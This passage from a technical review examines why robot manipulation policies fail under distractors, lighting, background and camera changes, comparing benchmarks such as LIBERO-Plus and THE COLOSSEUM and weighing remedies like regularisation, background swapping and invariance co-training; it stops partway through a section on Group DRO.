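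An ordinary policy's success rate at closing a coffee maker fell from 75% with no distractors to 30% when its input included the positions of an apple, an orange and a banana. The fruit wasn't new to the policy, because each condition had its own policy, trained with the same distractors' positions in its input.

With only 25 original demonstrations, the fruit's positions could predict the arm's movements by chance. Christie and colleagues may have added to the problem when they expanded the data with copies of each demonstration. They made the copies by rotating the arm's path and all the objects together around the robot's base, and by mirroring them. In the rotated copies, the banana kept its position relative to the coffee maker, so a policy could partly infer where the coffee maker was from the banana. Christie and colleagues didn't test whether this affected the results.

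One remedy, inner product regularisation, adds a penalty to the training loss. The idea is that if moving an object, such as a banana, has no effect on the robot's action in one state, it should have no effect in similar states either.

Let s be the list of n positions and other measurements, and let the action consist of m numbers, with m smaller than n. The matrix J contains the derivatives of the action with respect to s, so a small change Δ in the list changes the action by about JΔ. The squared size of that change is

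‖JΔ‖² = Δᵀ A Δ, where A = JᵀJ

At most m independent directions of change can affect the action, and at least n − m have no effect. Ordinary training doesn't ensure that these ignored directions are the same in different states. The method therefore groups states in which the policy responds to similar changes and averages A within each group. If Ā is this average, ΔᵀĀΔ is zero only when every state in the group ignores Δ. If they all ignore the same n − m directions, the n − m smallest eigenvalues of Ā are zero. The penalty is the share that these eigenvalues contribute to the total:

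penalty = (λₘ₊₁ + … + λₙ) / (λ₁ + … + λₙ)

The eigenvalues are ordered from largest to smallest. Training treats the denominator as a constant, so the policy can't reduce the penalty just by becoming more sensitive to what it already uses. For policies that output a probability distribution over actions, the Fisher information matrix replaces A.

For example, suppose the action is a single number and the list contains only the positions of the coffee maker and the banana. The policy gives them weights of 1 and ½ in one state, and 1 and −½ in another. The eigenvalues of the average are 1 and ¼, so the penalty is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. If the banana's weight were zero in both states, the penalty would be zero.

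But the penalty is also zero if the banana's weight is ½ in both states. The method discourages reliance on the banana that varies between similar states, so a policy could still rely on a steady spurious correlation. In a simulation, Christie and colleagues made irrelevant numbers closely track the goal's position during training, then removed the link for the test. The regularised policies ended about half as far from the goal as the ordinary ones, but they still missed it. The method may have helped only partly because the correlation was steady during training.

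In the coffee-maker task, the regularised policy succeeded in 60 to 80% of trials, whatever the number of distractors. Across three tasks, the two policies performed about equally without distractors, at 75.0% and 73.3%. With three pieces of fruit as distractors, the regularised policy succeeded in 56.7% of trials and the ordinary one in 18.3%. Both faced the same physical obstacles, so the gap must come from what the policies learned.

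Christie and colleagues ran only 20 trials for each combination of method, task and number of distractors, so they could have missed a moderate decline in the regularised policy's performance. When they shifted a distractor by a centimetre, the regularised policy's action changed only 15 to 19% less than the ordinary policy's, which seems too small a difference to fully explain a threefold rise in success. Regularisation also makes training about five times slower, and they haven't tried it on policies that use images.

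### Changes that the robot makes itself

A robot can also create its own clutter. Suppose one policy puts a potato in a bowl, and a second moves the bowl to a cabinet. If the second policy learned only from recordings of an empty bowl, the potato may make it fail. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *BOSS*, call this problem observation space shift.

A scene can be described by statements that are true or false, such as "the potato is in the bowl". Each robot skill has preconditions, which must be true before it starts, and effects, which it makes true. A statement is irrelevant to a skill if it is neither. An observation space shift occurs when an irrelevant statement becomes true or false in a way that changes the camera image and makes the skill less reliable.

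Yang and colleagues tested four policies on 44 single-step tasks from LIBERO, with and without one such change. Depending on the policy, the change lowered the success rate on 50 to 68% of the tasks. On those tasks, success rates fell by an average of 34 to 67% of their original value. These averages overstate the typical effect because they exclude tasks where the success rate stayed the same or improved. Chance probably also caused some of the drops. Two or three changes lowered success rates more than one did.

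If the bowl was empty in every training recording, its contents couldn't help predict the action, so adding a potato is a diversity shift rather than a spurious cue in the strict sense. The potato might also get in the gripper's way.

*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* uses a food-packing task to show how a robot's own progress can become a spurious cue. Every training episode began with two burgers on the table, and the robot always packed one before moving on to the fries. A single remaining burger therefore predicted that the fries came next. When a test began with only one burger, the policies skipped it and went for the fries.

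Yang and colleagues also tried to prevent observation space shift with more varied data. They replayed the recorded movements in 1,727 altered scenes, which gave them 57,000 demonstrations instead of 2,000. On the altered tasks, one policy's success rate rose from 25% to 31%, OpenVLA's stayed at 54%, and the other two policies' rates fell by 10 and 13 percentage points.

This result contrasts with the large gains Chavan and colleagues got from pasting distractors into images. The new training data probably included scenes like the altered test scenes, so a lack of similar examples is unlikely to explain the result. The policies may have had trouble learning from such a varied dataset. That would also have lowered their success on the unaltered tasks, but Yang and colleagues compared the two training sets only on altered tasks.

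### Why LIBERO-Plus seems to disagree

Some policies appear to perform much better in clutter in *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a benchmark that alters LIBERO's scenes in seven ways. When object layouts were altered, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 93.9% of trials in one group of tasks and 59.1% in another. Both rates are far above the scores of under 10% on Vo and colleagues' cluttered table.

The two tests may not measure the same thing. *Libra-VLA* (2026) describes the layout changes as new starting positions for the task's objects, which is different from adding distractors. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) attributes its own model's 21-point loss on layouts to unfamiliar object positions. An overall layout score can therefore reveal little about the effect of added objects unless they are scored separately from moved targets.

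The training scenes also differ. LIBERO's usually contain several objects, so a robot can't rely on grasping whatever is there, whereas that rule fitted all of Vo and colleagues' demonstrations. Familiarity with the distractors can't be the main reason for the failures in their tests. The distractors in the main test had been targets in training, which might have made the robot more likely to grasp them, but π0 succeeded in only 11% of trials even when the target and all four distractors were new.

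Policies may ignore added objects in LIBERO because they barely use the image to find the target. In *LIBERO-VPro*, policies succeeded even when objects were mostly hidden, which fits this explanation. In *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models*, a model without robot pretraining scored 97.4% on LIBERO, about as well as models with it, and the researchers suspect that memorised movements are enough to pass. An extra mug wouldn't disturb a policy that goes to a memorised place, unless the mug was in the way.

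Robustness also varies between models. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that one model's success rate fell from 96.8% on the original tasks to 79.1% on altered layouts. The model in *ΔWAM* (2026) succeeded in 87.8% of all altered trials, but in only 58.4% of those with altered layouts.

The conflict seems most likely to come from differences in the training scenes and from policies memorising positions. An experimenter could test for memorisation by adding distractors to LIBERO scenes, first with the target in its usual place and then with the target moved. A policy that relies on a memorised position should pass the first test and fail the second, even if no distractor resembles the target or blocks the arm.

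## What changes of lighting, background and camera cost a robot

A new lamp or a moved camera can alter nearly every pixel without changing the task, whereas a distractor alters one part of an image. Researchers usually test such changes one at a time, so their results show how much a new background lowers a robot's performance compared with changes that have little to do with background cues.

### How biased data lead to lighting failures

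A camera records roughly the light that reaches a surface multiplied by the fraction the surface reflects. A red mug might reflect 80% of red light and 10% of green light, and a green pepper the reverse. In white light, a policy can find the mug by looking for something more red than green. Under a purely green lamp, both objects return only green light, and the mug just looks darker than the pepper. Shadows also create edges where no object ends, and highlights slide across a shiny surface as the lamp or the object moves.

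If the training data contain too few lighting conditions, training does not push a policy to cope with changes in lighting. When a laboratory records every demonstration under one ceiling lamp, features that work only under that lamp fit the demonstrations perfectly. A new lamp is then a diversity shift, meaning a condition missing from the training data, rather than the failure of a shortcut.

Lighting can also become a cue if it correlates with one task. A policy trained on mug tasks recorded in the morning and plate tasks recorded in the afternoon may reach for the plate when asked for the mug in the afternoon, even though afternoon light was common in its training data.

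In a popular story with the same moral, an army trains a neural network to spot tanks in photographs, but the network learns to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. The details vary, and nobody seems to have traced the story to a documented experiment, so it can illustrate the problem but shouldn't be treated as evidence.

Testing a robot under a new lamp checks whether its training data covered enough lighting conditions. To find out whether a policy uses lighting as a cue, an experimenter would have to swap familiar lights between tasks, as Xing and colleagues did with cameras. The studies below all introduce new lights, so they could miss a policy's reliance on that cue.

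### Early tests of one change at a time

In *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested a mobile robot that had to pick up a named object from a cabinet top. Its policy had learned from more than 115,000 demonstrations at three locations, with the robot's head always at the same angle. They changed the lighting with LED lamps and coloured filters, and the camera view by turning the robot's head.

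| Change | Success rate | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 12 |
| New background behind the workspace | 88.9% | 36 |
| New lighting | 83.3% | 24 |
| New distractors | 80.6% | 36 |
| New table surface | 52.8% | 36 |
| New camera angle | 45.8% | 24 |

With so few trials, the small drops for background, lighting and distractors could be due to chance, but the other two drops are too large for that to be likely. Xie and colleagues covered the wall and the table with the same patterned paper, so the pattern can't explain why the table mattered so much more than the wall. They point out that the training data already included varied backgrounds. Another possible reason is that the table surrounds the object in the image, so a new pattern there changes the edges that the policy uses to find and grasp it.

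The training also included random changes to the images' colours and brightness, which may have made the policy less sensitive to the lamps.

Xie and colleagues ran similar tests in a simulator, where they could control how many environments the training data covered. Increasing the number of training environments from 5 to 100 reduced the largest loss for any single factor from about 40 percentage points to less than 10. This is good evidence that gaps in the training data's coverage caused most of the brittleness in those tasks.

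Pumacay, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *THE COLOSSEUM*, found lighting more harmful. They took 20 simulated tasks and varied 14 factors, including the colour, texture and size of objects, the table, the lighting, the camera and physical properties such as friction. They tested five models, four of them trained on 100 unaltered demonstrations per task. Most single changes lowered success rates by 30 to 50%, and all the changes together lowered them by at least 75%. Distractors, the target's colour and the lighting lowered them the most.

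The two rankings needn't conflict, since each depends on how strong the changes were and what the policies had been trained on. *THE COLOSSEUM* gave the lamps random colours from a range that went down to complete darkness, so brightness varied as well as colour. None of the 100 demonstrations had varied lighting, and two of the models had no pretraining on real images.

Those two models, PerAct and RVT, combine colour images with depth measurements to build a three-dimensional picture of the scene. They worked well when the camera was moved, because that picture stays much the same wherever the camera is. But they failed when colours changed, so robustness to viewpoint and robustness to lighting seem to need different abilities.

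Pumacay and colleagues also trained PerAct on demonstrations with all the changes applied at once. Its success rate in such scenes rose from 6.4% to 27.5%, compared with 34.5% for the original policy in unaltered scenes. Training on the changes therefore closed about three quarters of the gap. Some of the remaining gap may be unavoidable, because the altered tasks are harder.

In *What Makes Pre-trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?*, Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2023) tested whether pretraining on more relevant images could be an alternative to covering every condition in the training data. They took 15 pretrained vision networks, kept each one fixed, and trained a small policy on its output for each of ten simulated tasks. They then changed the lighting, textures or distractors.

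Networks designed for robot manipulation, some pretrained on videos of people handling objects, did well in the training conditions. When conditions changed, they did no better than networks trained on ImageNet photographs, and the best manipulation network ranked seventh of the 15.

Burns and colleagues found that the best predictor of a vision transformer's robustness was how well its attention outlined the objects in an image, although the networks had not been trained to do this. They measured it with the Jaccard index, the area shared by the attention map and the true outline divided by the total area the two cover. Accuracy on ImageNet and success in the training conditions were weaker predictors. This fits the idea that a policy is more robust when its visual input separates objects from their surroundings, but it is only a correlation, and the networks also differed in their training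 data and methods.

### LIBERO-Plus

*LIBERO-Plus* extends these tests to newer VLA models. Its creators made 10,030 variants of LIBERO's scenes, each with a change to one of seven factors:

- **Lighting:** the light's colour or direction, the strength of highlights, or whether objects cast shadows
- **Background:** the texture of the walls or the work surface
- **Camera:** its distance (up to twice the original), its position around the scene (by 15 to 75 degrees) or its orientation (by 2 to 10 degrees)
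- **Robot:** the initial angles of the arm's joints
- **Instruction:** longer wording, indirect descriptions of objects or more steps of reasoning
- **Noise:** blur and other distortions of the image
- **Layout:** extra objects, or a new position for the target

None of the ten models tested was trained on the altered scenes. The table gives success rates in percent. The paper also includes preliminary results with different values, but all the scores for altered scenes here come from the finished benchmark.

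| Model | Unaltered | Background | Lighting | Instruction | Layout | Noise | Robot | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 93.3 | 88.7 | 79.5 | 74.2 | 75.8 | 31.9 | 56.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all tasks | 97.6 | 91.0 | 92.7 | 81.0 | 68.7 | 78.6 | 21.7 | 55.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 93.6 | 76.8 | 70.5 | 69.9 | 49.9 | 38.7 | 10.4 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 91.6 | 88.4 | 77.6 | 74.2 | 73.5 | 31.2 | 55.2 |
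| π0 | 94.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 | 58.8 | 68.9 | 79.0 | 6.0 | 13.8 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 73.2 | 73.2 | 61.0 | 68.8 | 74.4 | 21.6 | 65.1 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 81.0 | 69.0 | 69.6 | 31.9 | 21.2 | 46.2 | 1.8 |
| NORA | 87.9 | 58.6 | 45.7 | 65.1 | 62.1 | 12.8 | 37.0 | 2.2 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 17.1 | 43.7 | 41.6 | 38.0 | 10.9 | 27.9 | 0.1 |
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 34.8 | 8.1 | 23.0 | 28.5 | 15.2 | 3.5 | 0.8 |
| Average | 90.6 | 71.6 | 67.1 | 62.8 | 58.5 | 49.1 | 26.6 | 26.1 |

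On average, a new background or new lighting reduces a robot's performance the least, and a new camera view or starting pose reduces it by far the most. But these effects are hard to compare because the factors have no common scale. Moving a camera 75 degrees around a table is a much more drastic change than switching off the shadows.

### Why some models cope with new lighting

Several models' success rates fell by only about ten points under new lighting. To find out why, the researchers replaced camera images with black frames. When they did this for every camera, success fell to nearly zero. When they did it only for the camera overlooking the table, three models that also had a wrist camera still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of trials.

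The researchers conclude that the wrist camera makes the robot more robust to lighting because its close-up view stays fairly stable when the light changes. The results for OpenVLA-OFT support this conclusion. Without its wrist camera, its success rate was 12 points lower under new lighting and 46 points lower with a moved table camera, but the same with new backgrounds.

This explanation is incomplete, however. The black-frame test shows that the wrist view is often enough for a task, but not that this view changes less when the lighting does. A coloured lamp also tints the wrist camera's image. The models without a wrist camera that did worst, such as OpenVLA, differ from the others in many ways besides the camera.

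The models' performance collapses when all cameras are black, which shows that they don't simply replay a memorised movement. They still may not use the image to locate the target, because a black frame is unlike anything in training and could disrupt the movement for that reason alone.

### Moved targets and changed instructions

When added objects and moved targets were scored separately, added objects barely affected π0, π0-FAST, RIPT-VLA, UniVLA and WorldVLA, but moving the target reduced their success a lot. A policy that goes to memorised positions should behave this way, so the result supports the earlier explanation of why these models seem to tolerate clutter.

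When the researchers then removed the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on tasks that involve different objects. They report a large loss only on long tasks with several steps. Fang and colleagues also found a large loss on tasks that share a single scene. Both studies still suggest that the model can often infer the task from the image.

In another test, the researchers changed the target to a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success fell to nearly zero, and the arm usually still made the movements for the original task.

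### Whether several changes add up

Real rooms rarely differ from a laboratory in only one way. Let s₀ be the success rate without changes, s₁ and s₂ the rates with each of two changes, and s₁₂ the rate with both. *LIBERO-Plus* measures their interaction with a covariance that simplifies to

gap = (s₀ · s₁₂ − s₁ · s₂) / (s₀ + s₁ + s₂ + s₁₂)²

The gap would be zero if each change independently preserved a fixed share of the successes. Suppose a policy succeeds in every unaltered trial, in 80% of trials with new lighting and in 60% with a new camera view. Independence then predicts success in 48% of trials with both changes. The researchers tested OpenVLA-OFT in 2,000 trials per combination and found consistently negative gaps, meaning that it succeeded less often than independence predicts.

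Xie and colleagues had found the opposite in their simulator. For 16 of 21 pairs of factors, both changes together reduced success about as much as the harder one alone, which would be 60% in the example. Their real robot also succeeded about as rarely with a new table surface alone as with a new surface and new distractors.

Both results are possible. If two changes make the same trials fail, adding the second causes no further failures. But if each makes a borderline movement slightly less accurate, the two together can cause failures in trials that would have succeeded under either change alone. The studies used different policies and changes of different strength, so it isn't clear which pattern is more common. Tests of single changes may overestimate how well a robot will perform in a new building, where several conditions can change at once.

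### Scores from 2026

Changes in lighting or background only slightly lower the scores of several newer models. Some of these are world-action models, which predict how the scene will change as well as what the robot should do. The scores below come from *ResWAM* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), except those for ΔWAM, which come from *ΔWAM*, and those for MCF-Proto, which come from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

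| Model | Lighting | Background | Layout | Robot | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCF-Proto | 98.3 | 93.3 | 82.1 | 66.0 | 69.7 |
| ResWAM | 97.7 | 98.3 | 83.2 | 71.0 | 52.3 |
| VLA-JEPA | 95.6 | 93.6 | 85.1 | 67.1 | 63.3 |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 94.9 | 93.7 | 74.9 | 38.4 | 64.4 |
| LaWAM | 93.5 | 94.1 | 83.3 | 71.6 | 37.2 |
| Cosmos-Policy | 90.9 | 77.5 | 65.2 | 42.4 | 69.7 |
| ΔWAM | 86.8 | 94.1 | 58.4 | 96.2 | 60.9 |
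| Fast-WAM | 78.2 | 53.7 | 60.7 | 44.5 | 16.4 |

(The total of 87.8% reported for ΔWAM is hard to reconcile with its scores for the seven factors, which average 83.4%. Other models' totals mostly lie close to or below their averages.)

Small differences in this table mean little, because the same model can score very differently in different evaluations. Fan and colleagues report a total of 65.8% for π0.5, while *Faster-WAM* (2026) and *ΔWAM* both report 85.7%. For π0, *ΔWAM* lists the original results next to a rerun in which success rose from 13.8% to 61.0% with a moved camera, but only from 85.0% to 89.3% under new lighting. Sensitivity to the camera therefore seems to depend heavily on the fine-tuning and testing procedures, and not only on the model's design.

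Large-scale robot pretraining isn't necessary for robustness to lighting and backgrounds, since ResWAM was robust without it. ResWAM did use a vision-language model and DINOv3, both pretrained on other data. Robot data may still help overall. *Flex-π* (2026) reports that a competing model scored only 78.3% in total without its usual pretraining on about 38,100 hours of data.

A new background cuts Fast-WAM's success rate by more than 40 percentage points. The model learned partly by predicting complete future video. Most of each future frame is the same as the current one, so a network can predict well by copying the background. Fan and colleagues argue that this ties the policy to the background's appearance. They trained ResWAM to predict only the difference between the current and future image features.

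Their own comparison supports the new target but not the full explanation. On a set of two-armed tasks, the policy succeeded in 93.8% of trials when it learned to predict the difference, 90.9% when it learned to predict the whole future and 89.9% with no prediction. So predicting the whole future didn't hurt, and these figures don't isolate the effect of new backgrounds. *Faster-WAM* uses the same pretrained video model as Fast-WAM but scored 26.8 points higher overall on LIBERO-Plus, with gains for all seven factors, so building on a video model doesn't by itself make a policy brittle.

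### How much the background explains

A new background lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by 3.8 points, and new lighting lowered it by 8.4. Its losses for all seven factors add up to about 180 points, so these two account for about 7%. The share is about 16% for the average of the ten original models. These shares would change with stronger lamps or smaller camera movements, but the background is clearly not the main problem for the better models. It can be for weaker ones such as WorldVLA, whose success rate fell from 79.1% to 17.1% when only the textures changed.

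A small drop in performance when the background changes doesn't prove that a policy ignores the background. New wallpaper removes one cue to the task, but the policy can still use the furniture, the objects and their arrangement. When the researchers changed the target in the instruction, the policies mostly kept doing the old task. They were still relying on the scene, though apparently on which objects it contained and where they stood rather than on the texture of the walls.

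*DIVA* (Feng, Sun et al., 2026) tries to suppress irrelevant parts of the image directly. Its addition to OpenVLA-OFT scores each image patch's relevance between 0 and 1, based on the instruction and the patch's appearance, and weakens the patches with low scores. This raised the total on LIBERO-Plus from 69.6% to 72.6%. The small gain suggests that irrelevant patches cause few of the failures, although the model learns the scores from the same demonstrations and so may rate a patch as relevant because of a spurious correlation.

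Missing coverage explains much of the sensitivity to the camera. The creators of *LIBERO-Plus* fine-tuned the version of OpenVLA-OFT that handles all tasks on more than 20,000 demonstrations in altered scenes:

| Factor | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 55.6% | 92.8% |
| Noise | 78.6% | 89.3% |
| Layout | 68.7% | 77.6% |
| Robot | 21.7% | 30.3% |
| Background | 91.0% | 93.9% |
| Lighting | 92.7% | 94.9% |

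The same software produced the new training scenes and the test scenes, so these gains are probably larger than varied data would bring in a real building. Even so, more than a fifth of trials with a new layout failed, as did most trials with a new starting pose. Memorised positions could explain the failures with new layouts, since a policy may keep going to positions it saw in training, even when training included more of them.

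The failures with new starting poses seem to have more to do with geometry. From a new pose, the arm needs a different movement to reach the same place. Most policies express movements in a fixed coordinate system, so "move towards the handle" is a different set of numbers from every starting point. MCF-Proto instead predicts a rotation R at each step and describes the movement in the rotated coordinates:

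movement in the fixed system = R · movement in the rotated system

MCF-Proto builds the rotated movement from a small set of learned patterns. Yang and colleagues changed only this last part of the policy, yet it succeeded 66.0% of the time from new starting poses, about twice OpenVLA-OFT's rate. That suggests poor handling of geometry is a separate cause of failure, which better handling of backgrounds would not fix. However, MCF-Proto also did almost ten points better under new lighting, which geometry doesn't obviously explain, so the new design may help in other ways.

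Some shortcuts involve the object a robot handles rather than its surroundings. In a real-robot test in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, two policies learned to rotate a carrot and to move a banana backwards, and both policies did these tasks almost perfectly. The training data had linked each skill to one object, and both policies failed when asked to rotate the banana, although the table, the camera and both objects were familiar.

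### Simulated and real lighting

A simulator can miss much of how lighting changes affect images from a real camera. Cameras adjust their exposure and colour balance automatically, dim light makes images noisier, and strong coloured light can leave almost no signal in one colour channel. In *OpenLORIS-Object*, which used real cameras, lighting was the hardest of four factors for object recognition.

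To compare simulated and real results, Pumacay and colleagues trained one PerAct policy in the simulator and another on five real demonstrations for each of four tasks, then tested both under similar changes. Under coloured light, the two policies' success rates differed by less than five percentage points. Simulated and real success rates were strongly correlated for seven factors, including lighting, with R² between 0.74 and 0.94. Over all factors, R² was 0.614.

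The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because its data points are success rates on individual tasks, and a task that is easy in the simulator will often be easy on the real robot regardless of the lighting. The similar success rates under coloured light are more convincing, but they come from one model and only two variations of each factor on the real robot.

The effect of new lighting also varies between simulated benchmarks. *ΔWAM* compares models on LIBERO-Plus and on RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, which applies the same seven kinds of change to two-arm tasks. On LIBERO-Plus, π0.5 succeeded in 96.9% of trials both with and without new lighting. On RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, new lighting cut its success rate from 78.4% to 49.6%. By contrast, Fast-WAM's success rate fell by 19 points on LIBERO-Plus and only 2 on RoboTwin 2.0-Plus. So a high score under new lighting on one benchmark isn't enough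 to conclude that a model is robust to lighting in general.

Recent tests of lighting on real robots are hard to find. Feng and colleagues tried new tabletops and added objects, but not new lights. Fan and colleagues blame some of Fast-WAM's real-world errors on lighting, but they didn't vary it. One exception is in *ΔWAM*, where a two-armed robot with dexterous hands worked under red light, under green light and on a new tabletop. The scores give the average share of the task completed, from 0 to 1:

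| Task | Model | Standard | Red light | Green light | New tabletop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move ingredients | π0.5 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Move ingredients | ΔWAM | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Wipe a whiteboard | π0.5 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Wipe a whiteboard | ΔWAM | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

π0.5 did badly under green light and on the new tabletop, even though *ΔWAM* lists it at 96.9% for lighting and 94.6% for backgrounds on LIBERO-Plus. Each score is an average of only three trials, so single values are unreliable. On a simpler robot in the same study, π0.5 even stacked bowls better under coloured light than under standard light. But the drops on the new tabletop and under green light occurred in both of the tasks in the table, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

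The tasks and fine-tuning data also differed from LIBERO's, so the simulator's lighting may not be the main reason for the discrepancy. The robot that Xie and colleagues tested lost little performance under coloured lamps, and its policy had learned from more than 115,000 real demonstrations. A policy fine-tuned on a few recordings from one room has much less data from which to learn how objects look in different light.

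The scores also can't distinguish missing coverage from confused colours or a learned link between the light and another task.

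## Remedies and what they reveal about the cause

A remedy for brittle vision can also test what caused the brittleness. If a policy works again after researchers break a correlation in its training data or hide a cue from it, that cue was probably part of the cause. But most remedies have other effects too, such as adding data or discouraging overfitting in general, which could raise the success rate whatever the cause was. For instance, when Xing and colleagues added a third object to their two-camera recordings, π0 also trained on more recordings. The most useful studies compare a remedy with a control that has the same side effects. A remedy that fails is weaker evidence about the cause, because it may not have removed the cue.

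### Swapping the background

The most direct way to break a link between an object and its background is to put the object on other backgrounds. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) automates this for image classifiers. One network marks the patches of each picture that belong to the object, and another fills the hole the object leaves. During training, a program pastes each object onto randomly chosen backgrounds.

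Researchers tested training with swapped backgrounds on the Waterbirds dataset, after removing all the training pictures of birds on the "wrong" background. Accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background (worst-group accuracy) was 33.4% after ordinary training and 92.2% after training with swapped backgrounds. Both classifiers learned from the same birds, so a lack of information about the birds can't explain the original errors.

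More varied images don't fully explain the gain either. As a control, Roder and Schweighofer blended training pictures, pasted parts of one into another and changed their colours. This lowered worst-group accuracy to 15.9%. But their own method also resized, moved and rotated the birds, which accounts for some of its gain.

Waterbirds also suits the method unusually well because its creators made it by pasting birds onto backgrounds, so the swapped pictures closely resemble the test pictures. On Spawrious, whose dog pictures come from an image-generation model, the gain ranged from zero to 38 points. The version with no gain was one where ordinary training already scored 89.1%.

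The method needs someone to mark the object in a few hundred pictures (287 for Waterbirds), and it assumes that the background never matters. Filling with the picture's average colour instead of a generated background lowered accuracy by only about two points. Accuracy dropped sharply, however, when the marked area left out the bird's edges, probably because parts of the bird then stayed in the background picture.

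Edits to robot recordings are constrained because the object's position determines the right movement. A program can change the tabletop around a mug, but if it moves the mug, the recorded action becomes wrong. Swapping backgrounds also can't fully remove cues to the camera's viewpoint, because the viewpoint also affects how the mug and the arm look.

### Varying the light and the camera

Lighting augmentation varies the light in the training images. The simplest version multiplies an image's red, green and blue values each by a different random factor, which imitates a dimmer or coloured lamp. This takes almost no computation, but it doesn't create new shadows or highlights. Developers also have to know that colour doesn't matter to the task. If the robot is told to fetch the red mug, strong recolouring can remove the information that the policy needs.

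The timing of the augmentation may matter too. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) pretrained a VLA model on robot recordings with altered lighting, colours, backgrounds, viewpoints and image noise, then fine-tuned it on LIBERO's original demonstrations. On LIBERO-Plus, the model's success rate fell from 82.0% to 56.8% under new lighting and to 6.3% with added noise. The pretraining had included both kinds of change, so fine-tuning on uniform images may have undone much of the benefit.

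Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2025), in *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization*, instead train on varied images together with robot demonstrations. Many of the varied images show static scenes. The simulated images don't require accurate physics, and the real ones come from filming a still robot from many angles. This makes variety easier to get than if every image came from a new demonstration.

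The training compares pairs of images. Let z and z′ be the network's internal descriptions of two images. If the images show the same state of the scene from different cameras, under different light or with different clutter, the loss is

‖z − z′‖²

so training pulls the descriptions together. If they show different states, the loss is

max(0, 0.5 − ‖z − z′‖²)

which pushes the descriptions apart until their squared distance reaches 0.5. The network also learns to predict how the camera moved between two images and where the important objects are.

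This training can create a new shortcut. If most pairs with different states come from different datasets, the network can separate them by recognising the dataset, as in Torralba and Efros's "Name That Dataset" test. Yang and colleagues therefore draw half of each training batch from a single task, so that the network has to notice smaller differences, such as the gripper's position.

They tested the method on real robots that put a pen in a cup, opened a tap and used a kitchen rack, with 200 demonstrations per task. Under new viewpoints, lighting and distractors, it raised success by an average of about 40% (apparently percentage points) over ordinary imitation learning. It also did about 18% better than adding artificial views, lighting and distractors from image-generation models. One reason may be that the generated camera views worked for rotations of around 30 degrees but not for larger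 ones.

To check whether the extra images alone explained the gain, Yang and colleagues gave both methods the same 2,000 or so recordings from DROID. With ordinary training, the policy succeeded in only 20 to 30% of trials from new viewpoints. With invariance co-training, it succeeded in 60% of trials on one task and 70% on another. The training method therefore mattered as well as the number of images. But the two methods still differed in the information they used, because invariance co-training also had labels for camera and object positions. In a separate test, leaving out the tasks that used these labels lowered success from new viewpoints by 25 points.

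The experiment supports missing coverage as a cause of brittleness more than a spurious correlation. The researchers moved the cameras every ten demonstrations and didn't plant a link between the camera and the task. Learning to ignore the viewpoint could help a policy with an unfamiliar camera even if no shortcut existed. Learning this also takes a lot of variety. Going from 100 to 10,000 static scenes raised the success rate at new viewpoints only from 27% to 43%.

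### Scenes in which the task is hard to guess

Another approach keeps the scene's appearance but makes it less useful for guessing the instruction. *MESA* (Wilcox, Chang and colleagues, 2026) does this in a simulated benchmark. A program chooses a separate set of distractors for each training scene so that the robot could do several familiar tasks there. For example, if the scene contains an apple, a can, a plate and a bowl, the image alone doesn't show whether the robot should put the apple on the plate or the can in the bowl.

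The proof in *APT* suggests that when several movements are possible, a policy that ignores the instruction has a higher training loss because it can't predict which one comes next.

MESA also measures whether a policy that finishes a task has finished the right one. If S is the share of trials in which it completes the requested task and D the share in which it completes another possible task, the language following rate is

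L = S / (S + D)

Wilcox and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 7,000 demonstrations of 70 tasks. The table shows the fine-tuned model's results on three sets of tests. D is calculated from S and L.

| Test | Requested task completed (S) | Another task completed (D) | Language following rate (L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks, new sets of distractors | 62.8% | about 9% | 87.6% |
| New combinations of familiar steps | 46.7% | about 11% | 81.5% |
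| New kinds of object | 26.4% | about 33% | 44.1% |

On this measure, π0.5 would score only about 18% in Fang and colleagues' test of new tasks in LIBERO's familiar scenes. MESA's 81.5% for new combinations is much higher, which is what we would expect if varied scenes discourage guessing. But the two results come from different simulators and different sets of tasks. A direct test would be to train one policy on MESA's scenes and another on the same tasks with the distractors removed, then compare them in scenes with distractors.

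In most failures on familiar tasks, the robot didn't complete any task, even a wrong one, so following the scene instead of the instruction explains only a minority of them. But with new kinds of object, π0.5 completed a wrong task more often than the right one, perhaps because the distractors were familiar and the target wasn't.

This remedy needs a list of the tasks each scene allows, which is easy to produce in a simulator. In a laboratory, people would have to keep changing the objects on the table and record several tasks with each arrangement. But they wouldn't need to identify the cue a policy might exploit, because any cue that doesn't reveal the instruction becomes less useful.

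### Older methods that rely on exceptions

Before these robot methods, researchers had tried to prevent shortcuts in classifiers by changing the training rule. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) divides the training set by label and incidental attribute, such as waterbirds on land. It then minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise the largest of L₁, L₂, …, Lₖ

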